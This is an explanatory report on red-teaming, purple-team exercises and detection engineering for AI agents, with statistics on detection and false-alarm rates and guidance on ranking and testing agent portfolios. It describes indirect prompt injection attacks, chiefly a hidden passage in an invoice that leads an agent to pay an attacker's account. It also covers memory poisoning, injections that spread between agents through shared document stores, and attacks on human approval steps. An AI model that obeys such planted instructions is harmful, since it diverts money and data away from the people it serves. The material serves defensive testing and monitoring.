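# How red-team findings and purple-team exercises are used to improve and test the monitoring of AI agents

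## Red, blue and purple teams, and what can be monitored in an AI agent

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it would fare against a real adversary. Organisations now red-team AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases, browsers or payment systems. A large organisation may run many agents, and its agent portfolio consists of these agents and the models, tools and accounts they share. The red team is the people or programs that carry out the attacks. The blue team monitors the system, investigates alerts and responds. Whether anything stopped an attack and whether anyone saw it are separate questions, because an attack can be blocked without anyone noticing, or noticed but not blocked.

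### Where the colours came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours red and blue to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) set up red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. In June 1997 the US Department of Defense held an unannounced exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, in which the NSA played the red team and carried out mock cyberattacks.

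The "purple" in "purple team" refers to the mix of red (attackers) and blue (defenders). In an undated essay published by SANS, a security-training organisation, a practitioner at the security vendor SCYTHE describes how the practice developed over ten years of in-house work. The practitioner's colleagues began with automated scans for known weaknesses, moved on to penetration tests and then to covert red-team exercises, and finally found that defences improved faster when attackers and defenders worked together. This is one person's recollection, and the writer, whose employer has an interest in the method, does not credit anyone with the word.

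A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses, which the testers report as a list of findings. In a covert red-team exercise, the attackers pursue an objective without warning the defenders, so the organisation can measure how well its people detect and respond. In a purple-team exercise, the two sides work together openly and, after each attack, check what the systems recorded and detected.

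The SANS essay also gives a scale for grading attacks. A weakness in a penetration-test report is either open or closed, but an attacker's behaviour can be:

- prevented: a control blocked it
- logged: a record of it exists, locally or centrally
- alerted: the record set off an alert
- detected: a person or an automated process acted on the alert
- responded to: the defenders followed their documented procedure

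The first grade concerns stopping the attack, and the rest concern seeing it. An attack counts as missed if it raised no alert, or if it reached "alerted" but nobody acted on the alert.

### The records one agent leaves

Grades like these depend on telemetry, the records a system produces of what it did. A detection is a rule, classifier or model that reads telemetry and raises an alert. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has conventions for AI applications. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that these conventions represent each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a "span", one timed step in a longer trace. *BekchiAI* (2026), which presents a monitoring platform for agents, lists similar events and adds the web addresses an agent visited, the plan it announced and any action that a policy denied.

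For example, a scheduler prompts an agent in an accounts department to process the new invoices each morning. The agent opens a shared mailbox, reads each invoice, looks up the supplier and prepares a payment for a person to approve. The table follows one invoice through these steps, with examples of detections that could use each record.

| Step | Record it leaves | Detections that can read it |
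|---|---|---|
| Input | The instruction, the time, and the person or scheduler that sent it | A rule on who may start the agent; a classifier trained on known hostile prompts |
| Retrieved content | The text of the email, the invoice and the supplier's entry, or a pointer to each | A classifier that looks for instructions inside material that should hold only data |
| Model output | The plan, any intermediate text, and the amount of text processed | A second model that judges whether the output fits the task; a comparison of planned with actual tool use |
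| Tool call | The tool's name, its arguments (supplier, amount, bank account) and the result | A rule that compares the bank account with the one on file |
| Account used | The login or access token under which the call ran | A rule that alerts when a login reaches a system it has never used before |
| Effect on the outside system | A draft payment in the payment system's own log, and the network traffic that created it | The fraud controls and network monitoring that the company already runs for human staff |

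An investigator needs to be able to join these records. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example log entry for a single tool call that names the session, the user, the agent's version, the step of the plan that the call belonged to and the token that authorised it. A blue team can use such entries to find which calls in a session used a given token after the plan had changed. In the sample logs in *Agent System Operations* (2026), which cover a task similar to the invoice one, a planning agent splits a refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund system and a verification, under a trace number that identifies the request. Joining records is harder when each agent keeps its own log, as in the five-agent system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes. Those agents do not yet pass the trace context along, so an investigator has to join the logs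 afterwards to follow a request from one agent to the next.

Deciding how much text to keep is difficult. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records hold identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text) with pointers to the original, because logging full content is expensive at scale. *Clawed and Dangerous* favours hashes for privacy. However, hashes limit detection. A hash can confirm that an invoice is the same as one already flagged, but a classifier can't search a hash for a hostile instruction. If the original is gone by the time a purple team asks why no alert fired, the team can't test a new detection on it.

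Attackers can also exploit telemetry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports work on agents that manage IT systems by reading logs. Crafted requests planted misleading entries in those logs, which steered the agents into compromising the systems they managed. Cleaning the telemetry according to its expected structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

### Indirect prompt injection on the invoice

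Suppose an attacker adds a passage to one invoice, perhaps in print too small for a person to notice, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. The agent then prepares the payment with the attacker's account number. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads divert it from the user's task. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

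Very little of this looks odd in the records. The morning instruction, the login and the tool the agent called are all the usual ones. The hostile passage is in the retrieved content, if that was kept, and the wrong account number appears in the arguments of the tool call and in the payment system. The BekchiAI platform has a check that compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called, and sorts them into matching, unplanned and missing. Here everything would match. The check is more likely to catch an injection that makes the agent email the supplier list to a stranger, provided the agent stated its plan before it read the invoice.

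Detecting an attack is separate from stopping it. The person who approves payments may reject a draft payment because the account looks unfamiliar. No money moves, but the blue team gets no alert and has no warning of the next hostile invoice. Alternatively, an alert may fire immediately but sit in a queue while the payment goes out.

A rule could raise an alert whenever the account on a payment differs from the one on file. It would catch this attack, but it would also raise an alert each time an honest supplier changed banks. The rule's detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that does. Detection engineering is the work of writing such rules, testing them against both attacks and harmless activity, and keeping them working.

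### Why one run proves little

Ordinary software usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes language model outputs, by contrast, as "probabilistic, context-dependent, and difficult to anticipate" from the model or the prompt alone. Agents are harder still to predict because they choose their steps as they go. *AgentTrace* (2026), which proposes a logging framework, observes that agents combine tool calls, fetch outside knowledge and revise their goals mid-task, while current security and audit tools still assume deterministic or tightly bounded behaviour.

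The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, whether or not anyone notices. Suppose the hostile invoice succeeds in one run out of ten. A tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail and may conclude that the agent is safe. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at 29 runs. Detection rules also need to be tested over repeated runs, because the agent may look up the supplier before preparing the payment in one run and skip the lookup in the next. A rule that depends on the order of the calls may therefore fire in only some runs, even when the invoice is the same.

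For this reason a team keeps a regression suite, a stored set of past attacks that it reruns whenever the model, the prompt, the tools or the detections change. It may also retrain the model on the successful attacks so that it resists them, which is called adversarial training. Neither is a patch in the usual sense. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. It recommends putting several layers of defence around the model rather than relying on the model to be perfectly secure. If some injections will always get through, it matters a great deal whether the blue team can detect them.

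### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Red and blue teams need common names for attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes two public catalogues that supply them. The older is ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". It sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, and by technique, a way of reaching that goal. The current version is v20, dated 13 October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its section on company systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, as well as 703 detection strategies and 106 "data components", which are types of record such as process creation, file access or network traffic. This release added techniques that concern AI, but most of the catalogue describes attacks on computers, networks and accounts.

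ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. MITRE began it in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's ATLAS data (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen link to counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. The match is no longer exact, because in April ATT&CK split its tactic of evading defences in two, according to the v19 notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), while the July ATLAS data still has the single tactic.

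ATLAS has an entry that covers the poisoned invoice. It describes hostile prompts that an attacker sends through any channel open to the public, such as email, shared documents or a service desk, for an AI to read later, and it specifically mentions instructions embedded in invoices. According to the entry, such prompts can stay in the victim's systems for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. This matters for a portfolio whose agents read from the same document store. Another entry describes data theft through an agent's own tools, for example by having the agent send an email.

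ATLAS grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), to about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that new releases now come out monthly. Some of the growth must come from more people cataloguing techniques, so it is a poor measure of how fast attackers are inventing them. Each technique is also labelled by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, and "Demonstrated" and "Realized" are the higher levels. The entry on theft through an agent's tools is labelled "Realized".

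A team can compare its telemetry with the catalogue to see which techniques would leave no record. CyberDefenders claims, without giving figures, that most teams who try this find that nobody audits their language models' prompts and tool calls.

### Testing the model and testing the system

"AI red-teaming" often means something narrower than any of the exercises above. Majumdar and colleagues quote one definition in which participants interact with a language model to bring out "incorrect or harmful behaviors". They object that such testing concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the system around it, including the software, the users and the organisation's own procedures. In the accounts department, such a test would show whether the model obeys a planted instruction, but not whether the payment system accepts an unknown bank account or whether anyone would find out if it did.

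Sinha and colleagues make a similar case, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. In every AI paper, the team exploited an AI component, but none of these papers reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers take whichever way in is easiest, so each community was practising only part of what an attacker might do. Sinha and colleagues also consider and reject the opposing view that AI may differ so much from other software that applying the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change.

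Both papers are position papers from 2025, and the count covers only what teams published, which may poorly reflect what companies do privately. The two practices have also begun to overlap. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted attack scenarios for AI systems that MITRE plans to build into Caldera, its existing tool for imitating attackers. The first scenario is prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

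## What a penetration test shows and what a purple-team exercise shows

A company can test how its invoice agent would fare against an attacker with a penetration test, a covert red-team exercise or a purple-team exercise. All three might use the same hostile invoice, but they differ in what the defenders know beforehand and what the testers write down.

| | Penetration test | Covert red-team exercise | Purple-team exercise |
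|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can an attacker get in, and how? | How far would an attacker get before the defenders noticed and reacted? | Which records does each technique leave, and does an alert fire? |
| What the defenders know | Usually that a test is under way | Nothing, because only a few senior people know | Nearly everything, including the time and target of each attack |
| Unit of result | A weakness, open or closed | An objective, reached or not, and the defenders' reaction | A technique, graded from unseen to responded to |
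| Output | A list of weaknesses with risk ratings and fixes | An account of the attack next to an account of the defence | A grade for each technique, and new or repaired detections |
| What a clean result means | The testers found no way in with the time and methods they had | The defenders caught this attack on this occasion | Alerts fired for the attacks tried, with the defenders watching |

A penetration test shows that there is a way into the system, but usually not whether anyone noticed the testers using it. A purple-team exercise measures how well the monitoring detects each attack technique, but it shows little about how defenders respond without warning.

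### Finding a path

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008 for federal agencies, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare it with known weaknesses. During the attack, they try to exploit the weaknesses they found, which verifies each one they succeed with. If they find a weakness impossible to exploit, they move on to another. Their final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

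Suppose the testers hide instructions in an invoice and the agent prepares a payment to an account they chose. One success proves that the attack path exists, even if nine other attempts failed. The report would not show how much of the attack the blue team saw. The share of attempts that worked also wouldn't be an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed, because penetration testers drop dead ends and follow up leads as they search for a way in.

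However, this is only the usual output, and a penetration test can show more. NIST says that such a test "can also be useful" for determining defenders' ability to detect and respond. Testers usually keep written logs as they work, so a blue team could later compare those logs with its own alerts. A company that asks for this comparison gets part of what a purple-team exercise provides, but only for the attacks the testers happened to use.

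A penetration test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. NIST warns that limited time often narrows a test's scope, while real attackers can take as long as they like. An organisation may also forbid certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours. With an AI agent, a few failed attempts are even weaker evidence, because the same attack may succeed on a later run.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for attack tests at banks and other financial firms, similarly states that conventional penetration tests assess technical weaknesses in detail, often in a single system. It also states that they do not assess a full targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

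### Grading each technique

SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021), a free public guide, defines a purple-team exercise as a "full knowledge" assessment. The red team shares its screen while it attacks, and gives the blue team the attacker's address, the target and the exact time. The blue team then follows its standard process to look for evidence, and a coordinator records the result. If a quick adjustment might make the attack more visible, the blue team makes it and the red team repeats the attack.

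The coordinator records whether the systems logged the attack and raised an alert, and how long the defenders took to detect, investigate and repair. Version 4 of SCYTHE's *Purple Team Exercise Framework* introduces a scale from 0 (no visibility) to 5 (an automated and tuned response) and sorts failures into five types, ranging from gaps in visibility to gaps in process. According to SCYTHE's release announcement, *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4*, this version also extends to AI systems, covering MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common security risks in applications built on language models.

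Security companies that sell these exercises record similar things. In Secureworks' *Collaborative Adversary Exercise*, the attackers pause after each action and ask the blue team for sample logs, to establish what the systems logged, what set off a detection and what reached the security staff. TrustedSec's *Detection Alchemy* describes a report that compares a client's defences before and after the exercise, with separate scores for detecting an attack, blocking it and making it unrewarding. Its example is an attack in which an intruder requests an encrypted login ticket and tries to recover a password from it. TrustedSec's consultants knew of no product that blocks this technique, but a company can make it unrewarding by choosing a password too strong to recover, and can detect it by setting up a decoy account that raises an alert when someone tries the attack on it. Both pages advertise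 services, so they show what the vendors offer but not how well it works.

For the invoice agent, the two teams might try 20 variants of the hostile passage, varying the wording, request and position in the document. After each one, they would check whether the company had kept the invoice text, whether the rule that compares bank accounts had fired and whether the alert had reached the queue. One success would be enough for a penetration tester to show that the attack works, but the purple team continues because it needs to know which variants the detections miss.

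A purple-team exercise may not show whether an attacker could reach the system. Orchilles and Piazza's *Building an Internal Red Team?* proposes a first exercise that skips the break-in and starts on a machine the team can already access. This saves time when the goal is to test detection, but some of the techniques that go undetected may be ones no outsider could use. Conversely, the monitoring might have an excellent detection rate even if the agent obeys every hostile invoice it reads.

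### How precise is a detection rate?

Suppose alerts fire for 17 of the 20 variants. The detection rate is 85%, but 20 trials are few, and another 20 variants of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

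(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 20 this comes to 0.794 ± 0.154, or about 64% to 95%. The company could be missing anywhere from about one attack in 20 to more than one in three. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of 69% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. More trials narrow the range, but slowly. If alerts fire for 85 of 100 variants, the range is 77% to 91%.

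A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in 30 independent trials is (1 − *m*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% only when *m* reaches 9.5%, so a team that detected all 30 attacks could still be missing nearly one in ten. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* for *n* trials without a miss, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 such trials.

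Since agents behave differently from run to run, a team will want to run each variant several times. Ten runs of each of 20 variants make 200 trials, and if 170 raise an alert, the formula gives an interval of 79% to 89%. That interval is too narrow unless ten runs of one variant are as informative as single runs of ten different variants. If a rule always catches 17 variants and always misses the other three, the 200 runs give no more information than one run of each variant. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs per variant and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same variant. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 36 independent trials, and the interval widens to 70% to 93%.

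A team also has to decide what to count as a detection. In the same exercise, 19 variants might leave a usable record, 17 might raise an alert and 11 might lead someone to act. The team could present any of these figures as "the detection rate", so its report should specify which one it used.

### Why the interval flatters the defenders

The calculation assumes that the variants are a random sample of the attacks the company will face. But one red team chose them, perhaps in a week, and probably using the same public catalogues that the blue team used to write its rules. The interval reflects the chance variation in which attacks the team picked from those it could think of, but doesn't cover attacks it didn't think of.

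Suppose half of next year's attacks resemble the ones in the exercise, and alerts fire for 85% of them. The other half use ideas that neither team considered, and alerts fire for only 40%. The overall detection rate is then 62.5%, which is below the interval's lower limit of 64%. Real attackers can also learn which invoices get through and send more like them, so the three variants that escaped detection could make up far more than 15% of future attacks.

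Some of the advice in the 2021 framework also pushes the figure upwards. SCYTHE describes techniques that may be logged as ideal for training threat hunters and improving detections, and techniques that may raise an alert as ideal for training analysts. This is sensible for a training exercise, but techniques chosen because the defenders expect to see something will produce a higher rate than techniques chosen regardless of what they can see. The framework also tells the blue team to check in advance that the target machines are sending their records to the usual security tools. A broken log feed that could hide an attack on an ordinary day will therefore have been repaired before the count begins.

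The error could run in the other direction, because a skilled red team that tries only its most difficult attacks may understate how often the company would catch a clumsy criminal. Even so, the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives, and controlled experiments on the variety of attacks give some idea of how much it matters. A company can reduce the problem by asking a second team, which has not seen the detections, to write some of the variants. It should also avoid quoting one rate for all techniques, because a high detection rate for hostile invoices does not show how well it detects data theft through an agent's email tool.

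### False alarms on an ordinary day

During an exercise, nearly every alert is real because the red team produces most of the activity under review. On an ordinary day, attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 harmless sessions a day and a detection rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The rule raises 100 false alerts a day. If there are also two real attacks a day and the rule detects 85% of attacks, it raises 1.7 true alerts a day on average. Only about one in 60 alerts (1.7 of 101.7) is real.

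A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the rule caught every attack, only 2% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 15%. For half of the alerts to be real, the rule could misfire on only 1.7 of every 100,000 harmless sessions. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing the original 100 false alerts would take 25 hours of work a day. A blue team with that workload would probably start to skim the alerts or raise the threshold, and either choice lowers the share of real attacks that anyone acts on.

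A purple team therefore needs to test its rules on a large amount of harmless activity too. By the rule of three, a rule that raises no alerts in 1,000 harmless sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or 300 false alerts a day. One day of stored telemetry would supply 100,000 sessions, almost all of them harmless. TrustedSec includes a similar step, in which its consultants and the client's staff filter known harmless activity out of a new detection and then watch for false alarms over time. TrustedSec gives no figures for how much this reduces the false-alarm rate.

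### Defenders who know that a test is coming

Critics of purple-team exercises can object that defenders don't behave normally when they know about a test. NIST considers covert tests in general a better indication of everyday security than open ones, because system administrators "will not have heightened awareness". The European Commission's 2025 regulation calls for covert tests for the same reason. The Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", which would change the outcome. The regulation therefore calls for code names and for as few people as possible to know about the test.

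Neither document measures the size of the effect, but the instructions in SCYTHE's framework suggest that it could be large. Managers relieve the participants of their daily duties, and colleagues cover for them. The red team announces when and where it is attacking. The blue team makes sure nobody isolates or wipes the target machines, because the exercise needs them to keep running. In a real attack, isolating a machine may be what the defenders ought to do. An analyst in the exercise is looking for one attack that certainly happened, whereas on the ordinary day described above, the same analyst would have about 100 alerts to read and no assurance that any of them was real. Any "time to detect" measured in the exercise is therefore a best case.

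The objection that participants know about the test applies more to people than to software. If nobody adds logging or changes a threshold for the occasion, a rule will fire or not fire regardless of who knows about the test. Results for the SANS grades "logged" and "alerted" should therefore carry over to a normal day reasonably well. Where people do the work, results are harder to trust for "detected", which requires someone or something to act on the alert, and for "responded to". The organisers can also limit the forewarning. The 2021 framework lets the coordinators decide whether participants learn beforehand which techniques the red team will use.

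Covert tests give better evidence about people, but little of it. NIST says they are slow and costly, because the testers must work carefully to stay hidden, and poor at finding weaknesses, because the testers normally use the simplest ones that will get them in. The European Commission wants the active phase alone to last at least 12 weeks. According to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a summary of the rules by the law firm A&O Shearman, the European banks classed as significant must run such a test at least every three years. If the defenders catch the intruders in their only covert test, they have one success in one trial, and the Wilson interval for their detection rate runs from 21% to 100%. A long test gives them several chances to notice something, but all in the same campaign against the same staff.

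Secrecy can also fail partway through a test. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for covert tests of financial firms, lists several ways. Defenders who suspect a test may depart from their normal procedures, which makes the result less realistic. Defenders may also call the police or react so forcefully that they disrupt the business. A real attack may begin during the test. The organisers can sometimes explain away a detection with a cover story, such as a local penetration test. In a covert test of the invoice agent, an unwitting member of staff might approve the false payment, so someone who knew about the test would have to be ready to stop the money leaving.

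### Which test should come first?

Since the two exercises measure different things, a company can use both. Orchilles and Piazza recommend starting with a purple-team exercise on common techniques, checking that the basic detections work, and only then moving on to covert exercises. They recommend this order because Piazza, who had spent more than five years on corporate red teams, had seen companies everywhere set up a red team that did well while the blue team fell behind. The findings piled up, the two teams started to resent each other, and eventually managers asked for a "more purple model".

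This advice comes from experience and has narrower support than it seems to. Orchilles also wrote the SANS essay on how purple-teaming developed, while working for SCYTHE, which publishes the framework that he and Piazza recommend. There he conceded that a covert exercise is the better start for an organisation that wants a baseline of how far an attacker would get.

European financial rules require a covert test first, then a full purple-team exercise within ten weeks of the end of the covert phase. The ECB stresses that purple-teaming "is not intended to replace" the covert phase. The organisers may switch to a limited form of it during that phase only as a last resort, for example when the defenders have discovered the test and it could not otherwise continue. For the full exercise, the guidance suggests that the two teams go back over actions that left no trace in the logs, actions that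 were logged but not detected, and actions that set off an alert which the analysts misjudged. These failures need different fixes. A covert test can show that the defenders missed an attack, and the two teams can then repeat the attack openly to find out where the process failed.

The two orders are compatible. SCYTHE lists both preparing for a covert exercise and replaying one among the goals of a purple-team exercise, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has combined a covert and an open phase in its exercises. Neither Orchilles and Piazza nor the European documents compare organisations that followed different sequences, so the choice depends on judgement about cost and what a company already knows. If nobody records the agents' tool calls, a 12-week covert test would be an expensive way to discover that the blue team can't see them, whereas a purple-team exercise could reveal it in an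 afternoon. A company whose detections already work has more to learn from a covert test, because it doesn't yet know whether anyone will act on the alerts. A company that starts with the purple-team exercise can't measure how its defenders would have performed before the repairs. This matters most if the company or a regulator wants to know how much the exercises have improved the defences.

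## How guidance says to run an exercise across many AI agents

A company with a dozen agents can rarely test them all as thoroughly as the invoice agent in the earlier examples. It has to decide which agents to attack, which attacks to use, and how often to retest. No single public document covers the whole procedure, so a team has to combine several and fill the gaps with ordinary security practice.

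AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* is a page of advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business to customers who run agents. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, is an introduction for organisations new to the subject. *AI security testing*, from OWASP's AI Exchange project, gives a more detailed procedure. The AI Exchange and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, jointly wrote a guide to red-teaming agents. The EU's rules for financial firms are the most exact about how testers should behave and what both teams must write down, although they never mention AI agents.

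### Listing and ranking the agents

In the OWASP AI Exchange, an exercise begins with a list of the agents, the software that coordinates them, their tools and data sources, and every route by which outside content can reach the agents, including retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. Staff may have set up agents the security team doesn't know about, so it makes sense to compare the list with the company's access tokens and its bills for model use. This suggestion is an inference from how companies look for unapproved software.

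AWS recommends matching the testing schedule to each agent's risk but gives no way to measure that risk. OWASP suggests starting with applications that are business-critical or handle sensitive data, and notes that internal applications may be less risky than external-facing ones. The OWASP AI Exchange's criteria for ranking findings also work for ranking agents. They are how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it.

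From this advice a company could score each agent from 1 to 3 on four things: the data it can reach, the actions it can take, its autonomy (how far it acts without a person's approval) and its exposure to untrusted content. The formula for combining the scores is an inference too, and another might serve as well:

risk = (data + actions) × (autonomy + exposure)

The first sum estimates how much harm an attacker could do with the agent. The second estimates how easily an attacker could take it over and finish the job before a person stepped in. Totals run from 4 to 36. An invented company with 12 agents might score them like this, where a connector is the software that links an agent to a system such as email:

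| Agent | Data | Actions | Autonomy | Exposure | Risk | Shared connectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 30 | Email |
| Invoices | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 25 | Email, document store |
| IT help desk | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 25 | Staff directory |
| Coding | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 | None |
| Recruitment | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 | Email |
| Sales | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 20 | Email |
| Contract review | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 | Document store |
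| Payroll questions | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 16 | Staff directory |
| Stock reordering | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 | None |
| Meeting notes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Document store |
| Supplier research | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Document store |
| Staff handbook | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Document store |

The company might put agents that score 24 or more in a top tier, those from 15 to 23 in a middle tier and the rest in a bottom tier. The customer-service, invoice and help-desk agents would then get the most attention.

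The scores depend on judgement, and autonomy is particularly easy to get wrong. The invoice agent scores 2 for autonomy because a person approves each payment. If that person approves 200 payments a day without reading them, the agent is in practice acting alone, and its total should be 30. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends attacking the approval step to test whether urgent wording, confusing requests or fatigue will get a bad action past the reviewer.

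### Tracing what the agents share

Ranking agents one at a time can miss attacks that pass from one agent to another. The supplier-research agent has the second-lowest score because it only reads websites and writes short supplier profiles. But it saves those profiles in the document store, where the invoice agent looks suppliers up. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page might get them copied into a profile, where they could affect a payment. The company should therefore move the research agent into the top tier and test the two agents as a pair. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends tests in which one compromised agent influences another.

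Shared connectors also help the team decide which other agents to test after a successful attack. Suppose hidden text in an email hijacks the customer-service agent. The invoice, recruitment and sales agents use the same email connector, so the team should try the attack on them straight away. If the connector passes on text that a human reader can't see, fixing it may protect all four agents. If the weakness is in the model, the team has to check every agent that uses that model, because the agents have different prompts and tools and the attack may well work on one and fail on another.

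Accounts need the same treatment. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's guide, includes a test in which the red team compromises one agent and tries to reach connected systems with its credentials. This measures the "blast radius", how far the damage could spread from that agent. In the invented portfolio, the team might find that the payroll agent's login can also reset passwords, because somebody copied its permissions from the help-desk agent.

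After the research agent's promotion, the company has four agents in the top tier, five in the middle and three at the bottom. It might run a purple-team exercise on each top-tier agent every quarter, with 20 attack variants, and on each middle-tier agent twice a year, with 10. The bottom three would get only automated attacks. If the two teams spend 15 minutes on each variant, the exercises take 80 hours a year for the top tier and 25 for the middle. Running the top-tier exercises on all 12 agents would take 240 hours a year. These frequencies are illustrative, since AWS asks for a regular schedule without specifying one.

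### Choosing the attacks

AWS advises building a library of attack scenarios, mainly from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks of agents (OWASP, 2025). AWS says the library should cover misuse of tools, ways around human approval, failures of coordination between agents, and "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in the notes that an agent carries from one session to the next. OWASP (2026) has since announced a taxonomy for red-teaming agents at each stage of their development and use.

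For each scenario, AWS recommends writing down a description, the detection that should catch the attack and the criteria for success. If the team expected the rule comparing bank accounts to fire and it doesn't, they know which rule to examine. Writing down the detection also lets the team find gaps before the exercise starts, when nobody can name one that should fire.

The OWASP AI Exchange adds several points about coverage:

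- The team should test every route for outside content separately. For the invoice agent, that means the email, the attached invoice and the supplier's profile.
- It should run long conversations as well as single messages, because an agent that refuses a request at first may accept it by the tenth message.
- It should send forbidden requests directly to a tool, without going through the model. If the payment system accepts them, the only protection was an instruction in the agent's prompt, which an injection may override.
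- It should decide in advance how much to cover and report any type of attack it left out as a finding.

Test attacks should also reach the agent the way real ones would. The AI Exchange advises putting a hostile document through the real intake process and checking that the agent retrieves it, before testing whether the agent obeys it. Otherwise, if a broken search index kept the agent from retrieving the document, the team could wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack. The team should also place hostile instructions in documents that rank lower in the search results, since agents sometimes retrieve those too.

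### Agreeing what the testers may do

Before the attacks begin, the organisers and both teams agree rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do and when they must stop. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's new *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, this step belongs to the first of the manual's eight phases.

The European Commission's 2025 regulation requires a test plan that lists the techniques testers may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. The plan must also set out the expected attack paths, a timetable and measures to control risk. Testers must not attack systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation, change systems in an uncontrolled way or deliberately interrupt critical functions. Afterwards, they must remove any malware and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

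Agents need more specific rules, and the ones here are inferred from ordinary practice. An agent can reach many systems through its tools, and some agent tests in 2026 reached real organisations outside their scope, so the list of authorised targets should name each tool and account as well as each agent. The red team should use test accounts, and any payment should go to an account the company controls. The organisers can also plant marker data, such as invented customers whose names appear nowhere else. If a marker turns up in an outgoing email, the team learns that data leaked and where it came from, without harm to a real customer.

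The rules should also state who can halt the exercise and when. Sensible stop conditions include a real customer's record appearing in an agent's output, a connection to an address not on the list, or the blue team finding activity that the red team did not cause. For the last case, the ECB's purple-teaming guidance describes a procedure called "catch-and-release". The blue team reports what it has found over a dedicated channel, the red team confirms or denies that the activity belongs to the test, and the blue team releases any account it had blocked. The ECB intends this for covert tests that the defenders have discovered, but it would suit any exercise on live systems.

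Cleaning up after an attack on agents includes deleting hostile documents and false memories. A hostile invoice left in the document store could hijack an agent months later, when people may have forgotten the exercise. AWS recommends measuring the quality of an agent's work before and after an exercise. A drop might show that some of the hostile documents or false memories remain.

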